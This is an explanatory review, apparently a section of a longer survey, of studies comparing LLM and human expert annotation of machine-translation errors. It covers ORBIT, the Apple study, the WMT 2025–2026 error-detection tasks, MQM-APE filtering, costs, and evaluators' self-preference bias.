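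Three experts independently annotated every translation using the RATE scheme. They typically marked five or six errors and spent a median of 14 minutes per translation, compared with about 68 seconds for WMT's ESA annotators on English–Russian in 2025.

Two of the three annotations served as gold. Popov and colleagues compared the third expert's errors with each gold annotation separately and averaged the two results, then did exactly the same for the LLMs. An error counted as found if the marked span shared at least one character with the gold span, and each gold error could be matched only once. (With a stricter rule that penalizes overlong spans, the LLMs lose much more precision than the expert does.)

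ORBIT comes in two versions. The single-call version sends one request to GPT-5.4. In the merged version, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each annotate the translation, and Claude then combines their annotations in a fourth call.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall of major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 65.3 |
| ORBIT, single call | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 74.7 |
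| ORBIT, merged | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with GEMBA-MQM's prompt | 43.0 | 24.6 | 31.3 | 45.0 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 33.5 |

The third expert had a precision of 44%, meaning that more than half of the errors this expert marked had no counterpart in another expert's annotation, although all three experts had the same training and plenty of time. An LLM with a precision of 46% is therefore about as precise as this professional.

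The merged version's recall is the most impressive result here. An evaluator can always raise its recall by marking more, and this one did mark roughly 30% more errors than the experts. Normally the extra marks would be doubtful ones and precision would fall. Here it didn't, so a mark from merged ORBIT was about as likely to coincide with an expert's as a mark from another expert was. It also overlapped with more than four fifths of the errors that the gold annotators considered major, whereas the third expert overlapped with two thirds. (These count as found even if the evaluator rated them minor.)

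The results don't show that ORBIT is better than an expert. Popov and colleagues warn that differences within the range of expert disagreement may not mean much. They also compared dozens of designs on the same 600 translations used for the final figures, so the winning design probably looks a little better than it would on new material. This alone could shrink a three-point lead, but the gap between 31 and 49 is much too large to disappear.

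Some of the LLM annotations that match no expert's may be real errors that the experts overlooked. Wang and colleagues judged that LLMs are often more sensitive to subtle errors than human annotators are. To look into this, Popov and colleagues had experts annotate another 600 translations, first on their own and then again after reading merged ORBIT's report. The experts marked 5.6 errors per translation at first and 7.0 after reading the reports, which listed 8.1. They evidently found many of the additional errors convincing, but people also tend to go along with a list they are given, and nobody checked whether the added errors were real. A second group of experts, who had the reports from the start, marked only 6.0 errors per translation.

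### Where the gains came from

Popov and colleagues varied one thing at a time, beginning with the prompt. They did this with GPT-5.2:

| What the prompt contained | Span F1 |
|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM's instructions and its three examples | 27.0 |
| RATE instructions with full definitions | 31.2 |
| Brief RATE instructions | 34.2 |
| Full definitions with short sample errors | 39.3 |
| Full definitions with short sample errors, plus two annotated translations | 44.8 |
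| Brief RATE instructions, plus two annotated translations | 45.7 |

So changing only the prompt raised F1 by almost 19 points. Full definitions did worse than a brief description of the task, and Popov and colleagues think that detailed definitions constrain the model too much unless examples show how to apply them. This may be specific to GPT-5.2, because the sample errors helped Claude Opus 4.6 only slightly and Gemini 3 Flash not at all. With all three models, though, the best RATE prompt beat GEMBA's prompts and prompts adapted from the MQM and ESA guidelines.

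The brief RATE-based prompt also beat the MQM-based prompt on WMT's MQM data, where the gold annotations were not made with RATE and so did not give it an unfair advantage. Its F1 was 38.9 against 36.2 for English–German and 47.7 against 39.3 for Chinese–English.

The annotated translations came from a small collection that several experts had worked on together, discussing their disagreements until they agreed. Popov and colleagues picked two translations that together covered about 85% of the scheme's categories and severities. Using more examples made the results vary less between selections but hardly changed the average.

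The quality of the examples mattered far more. When Popov and colleagues took examples from WMT's 2025 ESA annotations, F1 fell to 37.0, below the 39.3 they got from the same instructions without examples. Their experts had converted these annotations to RATE's categories and severities, so the format did not cause the drop. Annotations by a single RATE expert made little difference, and only those that several experts had agreed on helped consistently.

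A likely reason is that examples show a model how much to mark. Adding the two good examples to the full instructions raised recall from 30.9 to 39.8 and lowered precision only from 53.8 to 51.1. An example in which a hurried annotator missed several errors would have the opposite effect, because it presents those errors as acceptable. This could also be why some researchers find that examples don't help. But good examples can't make up for poor instructions. GEMBA-MQM's instructions with the same two translations reached only 34.7.

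With ORBIT's single-call prompt, F1 also varied by model, from 48.7 for GPT-5.4 to 24.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which marked 12 errors per translation where an expert marked about five. Gemini 3.1 Pro (47.9), Claude Opus 4.6 (47.3) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (45.7) were all at or above the expert's level. Grok-4 and the open models were below it.

These results only partly support the claim that older models are to blame for poor annotations. GPT-4.1 is much older than GPT-5.4 but scored practically the same, at 48.5, and did better than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 scored only 31.3 with GEMBA-MQM's prompt. A weak model does limit an evaluator, but the evidence that earlier studies used bad prompts is stronger than the evidence that they used outdated models.

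Merging added a further 3.4 points. Popov and colleagues used an LLM to merge the lists because models often mark the same error with different boundaries, categories and severities, which makes a simple vote impossible. The score depended heavily on which model did the merging. With the same three lists, Claude scored 52.1, Gemini 50.7 and GPT-5.4 only 48.0, which is lower than GPT-5.4 scored on its own.

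Popov and colleagues emphasize that different models complement each other, and merging three runs of one model scored lower, at 50.8. But that merger still achieved about two points of the 3.4-point gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from having several lists and a good model to combine them.

Several other ideas failed or helped very little:

- One call looked for errors of meaning and another for errors of form. Simply joining the two lists gave an F1 of 44.6, because precision fell to 37.6. Merging them with an LLM gave 45.5, also below the 48.7 of a single call. *M-MAD* splits the work in a similar way, though with debates that Popov and colleagues did not reproduce.
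- The model reviewed its own list. If it could only add errors, F1 fell to 47.8, and if it could also edit them, F1 rose to 49.1.
- Adding Grok-4 and Kimi K2 to the three merged models raised recall but reduced F1 to 50.3.
- Showing the model both translations of a passage at once did not improve F1, although it did help the model decide which translation was better.

### What it costs

Popov and colleagues estimate the cost of annotating 10,000 segments once:

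| Annotator | Cost |
|---|---|
| Professional expert | $48,920 |
| Person with good English but no training in translation | $6,500–6,865 |
| ORBIT, merged | $1,720 |
| ORBIT, single call to Claude Opus 4.6 | $345 |
| ORBIT, single call to GPT-5.4 | $85 |
| ORBIT, single call to GPT-4.1 | $60 |
| ORBIT, single call to Gemini 3 Flash | $20 |

The expert's fee covers about 3,500 hours of work. Merged ORBIT is 28 times cheaper by these figures, although the figure in the paper's abstract is roughly 20. A single call to GPT-5.4 is more than 500 times cheaper than the expert and reaches the expert's F1. Merging costs 20 times as much as a single call and adds 3.4 points of F1 and 7.3 points of recall on major errors. The extra cost seems worthwhile for texts such as medical instructions, but probably not for a first look at a new translation model's output.

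The human figures exclude recruitment, training and quality control, much of which must be repeated for every language pair. ORBIT's figures also exclude the work of the experts who prepared its examples, but the collection had only eight passages, with 12 translations of each.

### Other language pairs

If ORBIT only worked for English–Russian, it would be of limited use. Popov and colleagues therefore tried it, unchanged and still with Russian examples, on WMT data for five other language pairs. A second human annotator provided the comparison. The table also includes their simple adaptation of the ESA guidelines, which has no annotated examples:

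| Language pair | Gold annotations | Second annotator, F1 | ORBIT, single call | ORBIT, merged | Simple ESA prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | MQM, 2023 | 35.7 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 36.4 |
| Chinese–English | MQM, 2023 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 42.9 |
| Czech–German | ESA, 2025 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 32.1 |
| English–Italian | ESA, 2025 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 22.7 |
| English–Chinese | ESA, 2025 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 21.7 |

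On the MQM data, both versions of ORBIT agreed with the gold annotations better than a second annotator did. Examples in the languages being evaluated brought no improvement over the Russian ones, which suggests that models mainly learn from the examples what counts as an error, and that this carries over between languages. The simple ESA prompt also matched or slightly beat the second annotator on both language pairs, so reaching that level on this older data did not require an elaborate design.

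On the ESA data, ORBIT lost its advantage. It found far more of the major errors than the second annotator (74.4% against 37.2% for English–Italian, with a single call), but its precision there was only 11.6%, against the annotator's 20.3%. Almost nine in ten of its marks matched no annotated error. ESA annotators mark few errors, so many of the unmatched marks could be real errors that they missed or trivialities that they rightly ignored, and the F1 values don't distinguish between the two.

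The simple ESA prompt beat ORBIT on all three of these pairs, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants annotations like those of WMT's ESA annotators. Two annotators whose F1 against each other is 16.7 hardly agree at all, so an LLM's parity at that level doesn't prove much.

### Equal scores are weaker evidence

People also argue for parity based on scores, where LLMs caught up earlier. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) took WMT data that several groups of people had evaluated. They treated one group's MQM scores as the truth and ranked the other groups alongside automatic metrics. No annotator belonged to more than one group, since overlap would have inflated the agreement between groups.

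On the 2023 data, GEMBA-MQM was level with people who had used the same MQM scheme as the gold annotators. The figures are percentages of agreement with the gold scores, first on which systems are better and then on which translations of a segment are better:

| Evaluator | English–German, systems | English–German, segments | Chinese–English, systems | Chinese–English, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
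| GEMBA-MQM | 94.5 | 58.5 | 93.2 | 52.8 |
| MQM annotators, second group | 93.2 | 57.7 | 95.2 | 52.9 |
| MQM annotators, third group | 93.5 | 58.4 | 95.5 | 51.7 |

Other metrics did even better on segments. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, an LLM prompted in the style of ESA ranked above the human ESA annotators. 2020 was the only year in which the MQM annotators consistently ranked first.

Proietti and colleagues nevertheless think it is too early to claim parity. The English–German comparison has only 145 segments, and some of the human annotations may be poor. The segment measure tends to favour metrics with finely graded scores over people, who give round ones. The test may also be too easy, since a metric that considers only fluency did as well as the ESA annotators on the 2024 data. A metric can also rank first because it reproduces the habits of the particular people who made the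 gold annotations.

The suspicion about easy tests looks justified. On the Yandex data's deliberately difficult translation pairs, GPT-5.4 with GEMBA-MQM's prompt agreed with the gold annotations about which translation was better in 58.7% of cases, compared with 75.3% for the third expert.

Even if an LLM's scores truly matched an expert's, the LLM might not have found the same errors, since different errors can add up to the same penalty. In the medicine sentence, wrongly marking "immediately" instead of "take" as the major error would leave the score unchanged but send an editor to the wrong word. Differences between the LLM's and the expert's scores for individual segments can also cancel out when the scores are averaged over a whole system. An evaluator can even produce scores without looking for specific errors. For WMT's 2026 competition, Garland and Berger (2026) built *Pterodactyl*,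 which has GPT-5.4 score each segment without identifying errors or justifying its score.

In the ORBIT study, the models that were best at finding errors were often not the best at ranking translations. GPT-4.1 found errors better than Gemini 3 Flash did (F1 of 48.5 against 43.4) but was worse at picking the better translation from MQM-style penalties (61.0% against 68.0%). Merged ORBIT, which clearly beat the third expert at marking error spans, reached 69.3% on this ranking task against the expert's 75.3%, or about 18 fewer pairs out of 300. It matched or beat the expert only when the comparison used separate scores for accuracy and fluency. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse pattern, with large LLMs strong at evaluating whole systems but still struggling to find errors accurately.

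### Newer models

The latest models should do better if weak models were part of the problem, but the few available tests do not compare them with a second expert. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and small GPT-5 models to evaluate translations of memes based on films. Both automatic evaluators preferred the unaided translations of Claude Opus 5.5 to those of GPT-6 Sol for every film, while the human evaluator did so for only one. Bias towards related models can't be the whole explanation, since the GPT evaluators also preferred Claude's translations. The disagreement may partly reflect the taste of the single human evaluator.

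*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri et al., 2026) describes the winning entry in a six-team competition to mark and classify error spans in Arabic translations. GPT-5.5 marks the errors with inline tags. A far smaller model, trained on 1,125 annotated examples, then widens the tagged spans, because GPT-5.5 tends to tag a single word where the human annotators marked the surrounding phrase. The competition's score, which *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026) defines as the average of a span F1 and a category F1, was 46.9 for GPT-5.5 alone and 49.8 for the complete system.

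Before the final test, Alamr and colleagues analysed the mistakes of a related version. About 52% of the errors it marked matched nothing in the gold annotations, and it missed 34% of the gold errors. The Arabic texts had no second expert annotator, so we can't tell whether 52% is worse than a person would do. In the Yandex study, 56% of the third expert's marks matched nothing in another expert's annotation.

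## The view that the annotations are still unreliable

An LLM's annotations can agree with an expert's as well as a second expert's do and still be hard to rely on. Experts agree with each other so little that matching their level of agreement doesn't help someone decide whether a particular annotation is right.

Researchers who distrust the annotations add that agreement with human annotators varies widely by language pair, kind of text and model. Good results for English–Russian are weak evidence about English–Thai, or about English–Russian with a cheaper model. Users could measure agreement on their own texts by having people annotate a sample of the translations, but many turned to an LLM because they couldn't find or afford annotators.

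### The Apple study

Almaghout and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, published in October 2026. They used three sets of translations, most of them several sentences or paragraphs long:

| Texts | Scheme | Language pairs | Human annotations per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023 | MQM | 2 | 3 |
| Web pages | MQM | 70 | 2 |
| WMT 2025 | ESA | 14 | 2 |

The four LLMs were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. To test whether an LLM could stand in for a person, Almaghout and colleagues took out one human annotation, put the LLM's in its place and measured agreement within the new group. They repeated this for each human annotation and averaged the results. If the LLM is as good as a person, agreement should not fall. (With the 2023 data the new group still contains two people, who agree with each other as well as before, so the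 LLM's effect looks smaller than it is.)

For scores, they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the scores that different annotators gave the same segment. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, regardless of segment. An alpha of 1 means the annotators gave each segment identical scores, 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict, and a negative value means they agreed less than chance would predict. By a common convention, an alpha below 0.667 is too low to support even tentative conclusions.

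Alpha can behave unexpectedly, as some invented scores out of 100 show:

| Case | First annotator | Second annotator | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences | 90, 80, 70 | 85, 80, 65 | 0.90 |
| Same order, but one annotator is stricter | 90, 80, 70 | 60, 50, 40 | −0.29 |
| Two good translations | 90, 80 | 70, 90 | −0.36 |
| The same two, plus three worthless ones | 90, 80, 0, 0, 0 | 70, 90, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 |

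A strict annotator can therefore have a very low alpha while ranking every translation correctly. Alpha also depends on the range of quality in the data. When all the translations are good, small disagreements are enough to make it low, and a few worthless translations that everyone recognizes as such can push it close to 1.

Nearly all the alphas in the Apple study were below 0.667, for people as well as for LLMs. In the web data, people reached that threshold for only a few of the 70 language pairs, such as Russian–English and Chinese–English. The next table counts the cases in which agreement among people differed significantly from agreement between the LLM and people. In the ESA data, each combination of a language pair and a domain (such as news, social media or literature) is one case.

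| LLM | MQM, 70 pairs: LLM ahead | MQM, 70 pairs: people ahead | ESA, 44 cases: LLM ahead | ESA, 44 cases: people ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 11 | 3 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 18 | 6 | 23 |

Gemini looks like a good substitute for a human annotator in the MQM results but not in the ESA results. Of its 25 wins on the web data, 20 came from the 32 language pairs that don't involve English, where human annotators agreed with each other least. Almaghout and colleagues warn that such wins don't prove an LLM can replace people, because an unreliable standard is easy to beat.

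The results also depended on language and domain. For English–Japanese, Gemini and Qwen agreed with people better than people agreed with each other in every domain. For English–Bhojpuri (Bhojpuri is a language of northern India and Nepal), people agreed with each other much better than the models agreed with them in every domain. With literary texts, Gemini was significantly better than people for four language pairs and significantly worse for six, so a user could not have predicted the result from the domain alone.

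The LLMs did worse on error spans than on scores. Almaghout and colleagues counted two spans as matching if they shared at least one character, even if their categories and severities differed. On the WMT 2025 data, human annotators' spans had an F1 of 45 when compared with each other, while all four LLMs had an F1 of 30 or 31. On the web data, the figures were 36 for the human annotators and 23 to 33 for the LLMs.

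### Translations into the wrong language

The study's clearest failure was on English–Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety WMT had asked for. The human annotators consistently gave these translations zero, as their guidelines required. The LLMs gave them high scores because the meaning was right, even though their prompt contained the same instruction. Alpha, the measure of agreement, was above 0.90 for the human annotators in every domain but negative for the LLMs.

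Worthless translations pushed up the human alpha, so the high figure doesn't mean that the annotators were unusually good at judging real Egyptian Arabic. The LLMs' failure is still serious, because an Egyptian company that checked its translations with LLMs could approve a whole website in the wrong variety of Arabic.

WMT's organizers encountered the same problem in 2025. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, some translation systems produced Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. These systems reached the human evaluation because the automatic filter before it had not flagged them.

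The organizers then tested how well automatic scores identify catastrophic translations, which they defined as those that a human annotator had given less than 10 out of 100. For every evaluator they picked, with hindsight, the cut-off that gave the best F1. A selection of the results:

| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
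| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 23 | 15 |
| Model that sees only the source | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 13 |

The model in the last row is not given the translation, so its score is what an evaluator can get without any evidence. For Egyptian Arabic that score is 76, because most of the translations were catastrophic and an evaluator could do well by rating them all as catastrophic. Claude 4's 77 is therefore unimpressive. Both LLMs did much better at noticing that the Serbian was in the wrong script, which is easy to see.

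For Icelandic, Estonian and Russian, where output in the wrong language was not a known problem, the LLMs were about as good as the second annotator. So they can recognize a terrible translation, but they don't reliably recognize one that is terrible only because it is in a closely related variety. Almaghout and colleagues suspect the models are biased towards the variety that is more common in their training data.

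### The WMT 2025 error detection task

These tests concern scores, but WMT also held a competition in marking error spans. It used hard source texts in 16 language pairs, with translations from around 20 systems for each pair. For 14 of the pairs, a second person had annotated the same translations, which gives a human result for comparison.

Three teams entered, all with LLMs. Yeom and colleagues used o3 with inline tags, and Juraska and colleagues used GemSpanEval, their trained version of Gemma 3. Phrase, a translation company, used GPT-4o-mini trained on about 100,000 of its own annotated segments. The organizers added xCOMET as a baseline and gave it the reference translations. They compared the marked characters with those in the first annotator's spans, gave half credit where the severity was wrong, and computed one F1 for each language pair from its pooled segments.

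| Language pair | o3 with tags | GemSpanEval | xCOMET-XXL | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 28.3 | 35.4 | 17.3 | 93.4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 4.6 | 20.6 | 11.5 | 78.0 |
| English–Icelandic | 14.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 38.2 |
| English–Ukrainian | 9.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 36.9 |
| Czech–German | 15.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 35.0 |
| English–Chinese | 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| English–Japanese | 10.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
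| Average of the 14 pairs | 11.7 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 40.0 |

Phrase's system averaged 8.6. (The organizers report 47.5 as the second annotator's average, but that figure requires counting the two pairs without a second annotator as perfect agreement.) When the organizers averaged the F1 scores of individual segments, o3 moved into first place with 30.9 on these 14 pairs, still far below the second annotator's 67.5.

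The average exaggerates the gap on ordinary translations. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, annotators often marked the whole segment as one error. Two people who do that agree on every character, and these long spans dominate a measure that counts characters. The Apple study used the same annotations and found that people's agreement on *scores* for Maasai was remarkably low. Both results can be true if almost every translation is bad, because the spans then coincide but the scores may vary too little for a high alpha.

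Leaving out Maasai and the three pairs with translations in the wrong variety, language or script gives a fairer comparison. These are the averages for the other ten pairs:

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 25.5 | 29.2 | 27.1 |
| o3 with tags | 9.6 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| GemSpanEval | 29.6 | 6.9 | 10.1 |

Human annotators still score more than twice as high on F1 as the two LLM evaluators, which fail in different ways. GemSpanEval's marks were at least as likely to match the first annotator's as a second person's were, but it made very few marks and missed over 90% of what the first annotator had marked. The other evaluator, o3, both missed errors and raised false alarms, even though Yeom and colleagues had told it to mark an error only when confident. An editor could use GemSpanEval's marks to find some real problems, but could not assume that the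 unmarked text was fine.

### What WMT changed in 2026

WMT26 (2026) listed error detection first among its tasks and covered 21 language pairs, with languages including Northern Sámi, Kazakh and two minority languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. It describes a new scoring rule that pairs each marked error with at most one gold error and gives minor errors a quarter of the weight of major ones. An evaluator is therefore penalized less for wrongly marking a minor comma error than for wrongly marking a major error in meaning.

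The organizers also replaced the 2025 correction task with one in which evaluators only had to say whether a segment was free of errors. The aim is to find segments that a company can publish without paying anyone to check them. Entrants in the error detection task took part automatically unless they opted out, and a segment counted as error-free if their system had marked nothing in it. The organizers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which doesn't reward an evaluator for giving every segment the more common label.

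Identifying error-free segments is a useful test because it requires much less than marking exact spans, but it is still difficult. In the Apple study, two people doing this on the WMT 2025 data had an F1 of 47 against each other. Gemini, the best of the LLMs, had an F1 of 37, and DeepSeek, which rarely agreed with people that a segment was clean, had an F1 of 5.

The organizers presented their findings in Budapest in October 2026, in a paper that Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This helps anyone who can't pay for a large model, but it compares evaluators with each other, and the 2025 results show that the best evaluator in such a comparison can still perform far worse than a person.

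*In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 human-annotated error spans in translations by 48 systems. Major and minor errors are almost equally common, and none of the spans has a category. Only about a fifth of the translated segments in its analysis had more than one annotation, so comparisons between annotators can use only that fifth.

### Unfamiliar kinds of text

An evaluator can go wrong on material it was not designed for. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a system that sends GPT-4.1 mini three separate requests, about accuracy, fluency and consistency. Much of the 2026 test data was transcribed speech, and in trial runs the model marked "um", "uh" and their equivalents in other languages as errors. Kim and colleagues had to add a rule telling it to ignore them.

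The consistency check had a similar problem with grammar. In languages where nouns change their endings, it marked ordinary case, gender and number forms of a recurring term as inconsistent. These false alarms were mostly at the lowest of the system's four severity levels, so Kim and colleagues deleted all consistency errors at that level. Both fixes worked around mistakes the researchers had happened to notice. Someone who applies the same model to recipes or court judgments would have to find the mistakes it makes on those texts.

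Their system also ranked human translations oddly. Those made by correcting machine output came first or second in every language pair where they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3. Those made from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, below many machine translation systems. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or an LLM given only the source may penalize translators for moving away from the source's wording. Kim and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they had no human annotations yet.

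The organizers of the 2025 competition note that evaluators trained on human annotations do worse in domains they haven't seen. These evaluators also tend to give lower scores to translations into a low-resource language (one with little text to train on), because such translations are usually worse. A good translation may then get a poor score because of its language rather than its wording.

Other researchers have found the same gap between LLMs and people on more familiar texts. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues tested LLMs on a sample of WMT's 2024 ESA annotations. According to Almaghout and colleagues' summary, people consistently agreed with each other on error spans more than LLMs agreed with people. The sample, which *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) reused for a different experiment, contains news, social media and literary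 texts translated from English into eight languages. So the gap isn't confined to rare languages or the Apple team's own data.

### Telling good annotations from bad ones

Unreliable annotations would be less of a problem if users could tell which ones to trust. An obvious method is to ask several models and keep the errors that most of them mark. Alamr and colleagues tried this on the Arabic translations for their winning entry. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well agreement between models separates marks that match a gold error from marks that don't. This is the probability that a randomly chosen mark that matches has more agreement than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect filter 1.00. Agreement scored 0.70 to 0.74, which they considered too weak to use as a filter by itself.

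After the competition they tried combining more models, but a consensus of all eleven systems scored 49.0, slightly less than the 49.8 of their own entry. They point out that a consensus can't recover an error that every system missed, because it only chooses among errors that have been marked. Combining models raised ORBIT's recall but not its precision, so individual marks were no more trustworthy there either.

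### How much low human agreement explains

Supporters of LLM annotations can reply that these studies judge evaluators by a poor standard. Two people reached an F1 of only 12 on English–Japanese in the 2025 competition, so an evaluator that scores 10 may be about as good as they are, and nobody could use such data to tell an excellent evaluator from a mediocre one. The 0.667 threshold is open to the same objection. Almaghout and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic for such a subjective task, and that nobody has established a better one.

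Some of the human annotations are probably bad. For English–Hindi and English–Thai in the Apple data, agreement between the two rounds of human annotation was close to zero or negative, and Gemini agreed with one round far better than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues take this as a sign that something went wrong in one round, and suggest using LLMs to find such problems. In these cases, the LLM's low average agreement with the human annotations partly reflects the faulty round.

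The LLMs were not the best available either. They ran without examples and, in three of the four cases, with little or no reasoning. The Apple paper does not describe the examples that the researchers tried and dropped, so these may have been poorer than ORBIT's. On the other hand, the models may have seen the WMT 2023 annotations during training, which would make them look better than they are on that data.

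A better evaluator can close much of the gap. For Czech–German, the second annotator was far ahead of every entrant in 2025. Merged ORBIT later scored slightly higher than the second annotator, though a more lenient matching rule probably accounts for part of the improvement.

Low human agreement can't explain the failures on Egyptian Arabic, though, where people agreed almost perfectly and the instruction was explicit. It also can't explain the low scores on English–Ukrainian, where a second annotator reached 36.9 and no automatic system got above 9. Popov and colleagues did not test ORBIT on either pair, or on any low-resource language, so its results give users of those languages little reason to trust an LLM's annotations without checking them.

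## The view that annotations should be judged by their use

A third group of researchers thinks annotations should be judged by their use, not by their agreement with human annotators. On this view, an annotation is useful if an editor acts on it and the translation gets better, even if an expert would not have marked the same words. An annotation is also useful if it helps a human annotator work faster or more carefully.

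One argument for this view is that experts share fewer than half of their marks, so a mark that no expert made can still point to a real error. Another is that closer agreement with people may not make annotations more useful. In *QE4PE* (2025), professional editors corrected translations with highlighted errors, and highlights made by people helped them little more than automatic ones did.

Judging annotations by their use shows which ones were worth making, but not which errors the evaluator missed. In the medicine example, an evaluator that marked only the missing comma would pass because adding the comma improves the text, even though the patient would still read the wrong instruction, to take the medicine. Someone also has to decide whether the revised translation is better, and that judgement may be no more reliable than the annotations.

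### Correcting each error to see whether it matters

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, built this test into the evaluator. (APE stands for automatic post-editing, the correction of a translation by a program.) A single LLM does all the work:

1. It lists the errors in the translation, using GEMBA-MQM's prompt.
2. It corrects each error separately, always starting from the original translation. Three errors therefore produce three new versions.
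3. It compares each new version with the original and picks the better one. It does this twice, with the order swapped, because LLMs can favour a text for its position.
4. A program discards the errors whose correction brought no improvement and computes the MQM penalty from the rest. An error counts half if the two comparisons contradict each other.

Suppose the LLM marks two errors in "The doctor advised him to take the medicine immediately". It calls "take" a major mistranslation and "immediately" a minor case of awkward style. Correcting "take" gives "The doctor advised him to stop taking the medicine immediately", which matches the German, so the program should keep this error. Correcting "immediately" gives "The doctor advised him to take the medicine at once", which is no better than the original translation, so the program should discard this error, lowering the penalty from 6 to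 5.

The procedure can also discard a real error if the LLM corrects it badly. Lu and colleagues quote a Chinese customer's question from WMT's data, translated as "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" A human annotator had marked "situation" as awkward. If an LLM marked the same word but replaced it with "condition", the new version would be no better, so the procedure would discard a correct annotation.

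Lu and colleagues tested the method on 106,758 segments from WMT 2022, in three language pairs. They used eight open LLMs, all much weaker than today's best models. Two of them, the Tower models, were specially trained for translation. Each cell of the table has the figure for GEMBA-MQM alone, followed by the figure for the same model after filtering. The rankings are percentages of agreement with human MQM scores.

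| LLM | Errors per segment | Ranking of systems | Ranking of segments | Span precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.49 → 0.75 | 77.4 → 83.2 | 49.5 → 51.0 | 9.0 → 10.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.02 → 0.75 | 82.5 → 85.0 | 51.8 → 53.3 | 16.2 → 17.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.83 → 1.87 | 85.8 → 85.8 | 52.5 → 53.1 | 10.5 → 10.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2.20 → 1.68 | 87.2 → 88.3 | 53.1 → 54.2 | 9.9 → 10.3 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.67 → 0.50 | 83.9 → 84.3 | 51.6 → 52.5 | 9.8 → 10.3 |
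| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.30 → 0.91 | 84.7 → 85.8 | 53.8 → 54.5 | 9.2 → 10.3 |
| Tower 7B | 2.00 → 0.83 | 81.8 → 84.3 | 48.4 → 49.6 | 17.2 → 17.5 |
| Tower 13B | 1.75 → 0.88 | 83.6 → 85.0 | 52.1 → 52.3 | 21.2 → 21.4 |

The scores improved almost everywhere. Shorter lists alone don't explain this, because the segment rankings got worse with every model when Lu and colleagues discarded errors at random instead. The gains were larger on 1,000 translations from English into Assamese, Maithili, Kannada and Punjabi, where average agreement on segments rose from 34.9% to 40.2%.

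Filtering improved the error spans much less. On average, it removed 38% of the marked errors but raised precision only from 12.9 to 13.5. If the discarded spans were about as long as the others, the filter removed marks that matched a human's at almost the same rate as marks that didn't. Lu and colleagues did not report recall, reasoning that the method can't add marks. But it can remove correct ones, and by this estimate it removed over a third of them.

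Filtering also hardly changed the mix of categories. Awkward style made up 27% of the errors both before and after filtering, compared with 12% of the errors that people marked. The share stayed the same even though most of the discarded errors were minor and "awkward" was their most common label.

### One model in every role

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that using a single LLM throughout is a limitation. If the model misreads the source, it can repeat the error at every step. An LLM that misreads *abzusetzen* as "to take" will mark a correct "stop" as a mistranslation, change it to "take", and then choose its own version.

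The model may also favour its own wording. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had LLMs judge translations into English, and each one ranked its own translations first. The bias was stronger when the same model had also produced the source texts. Self-preference is not always mistaken, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that unjustified self-preference persists mainly on tasks the model does badly, and that reasoning at length before the verdict reduces it.

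Some apparent self-preference is just uncertainty. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for how good each evaluator was, the effect almost vanished on a set of mathematics problems but remained significant for seven of eleven models on a multiple-choice test. None of this research examines a model judging its own small corrections to someone else's translation, so it shows a risk for MQM-APE but does not demonstrate a fault.

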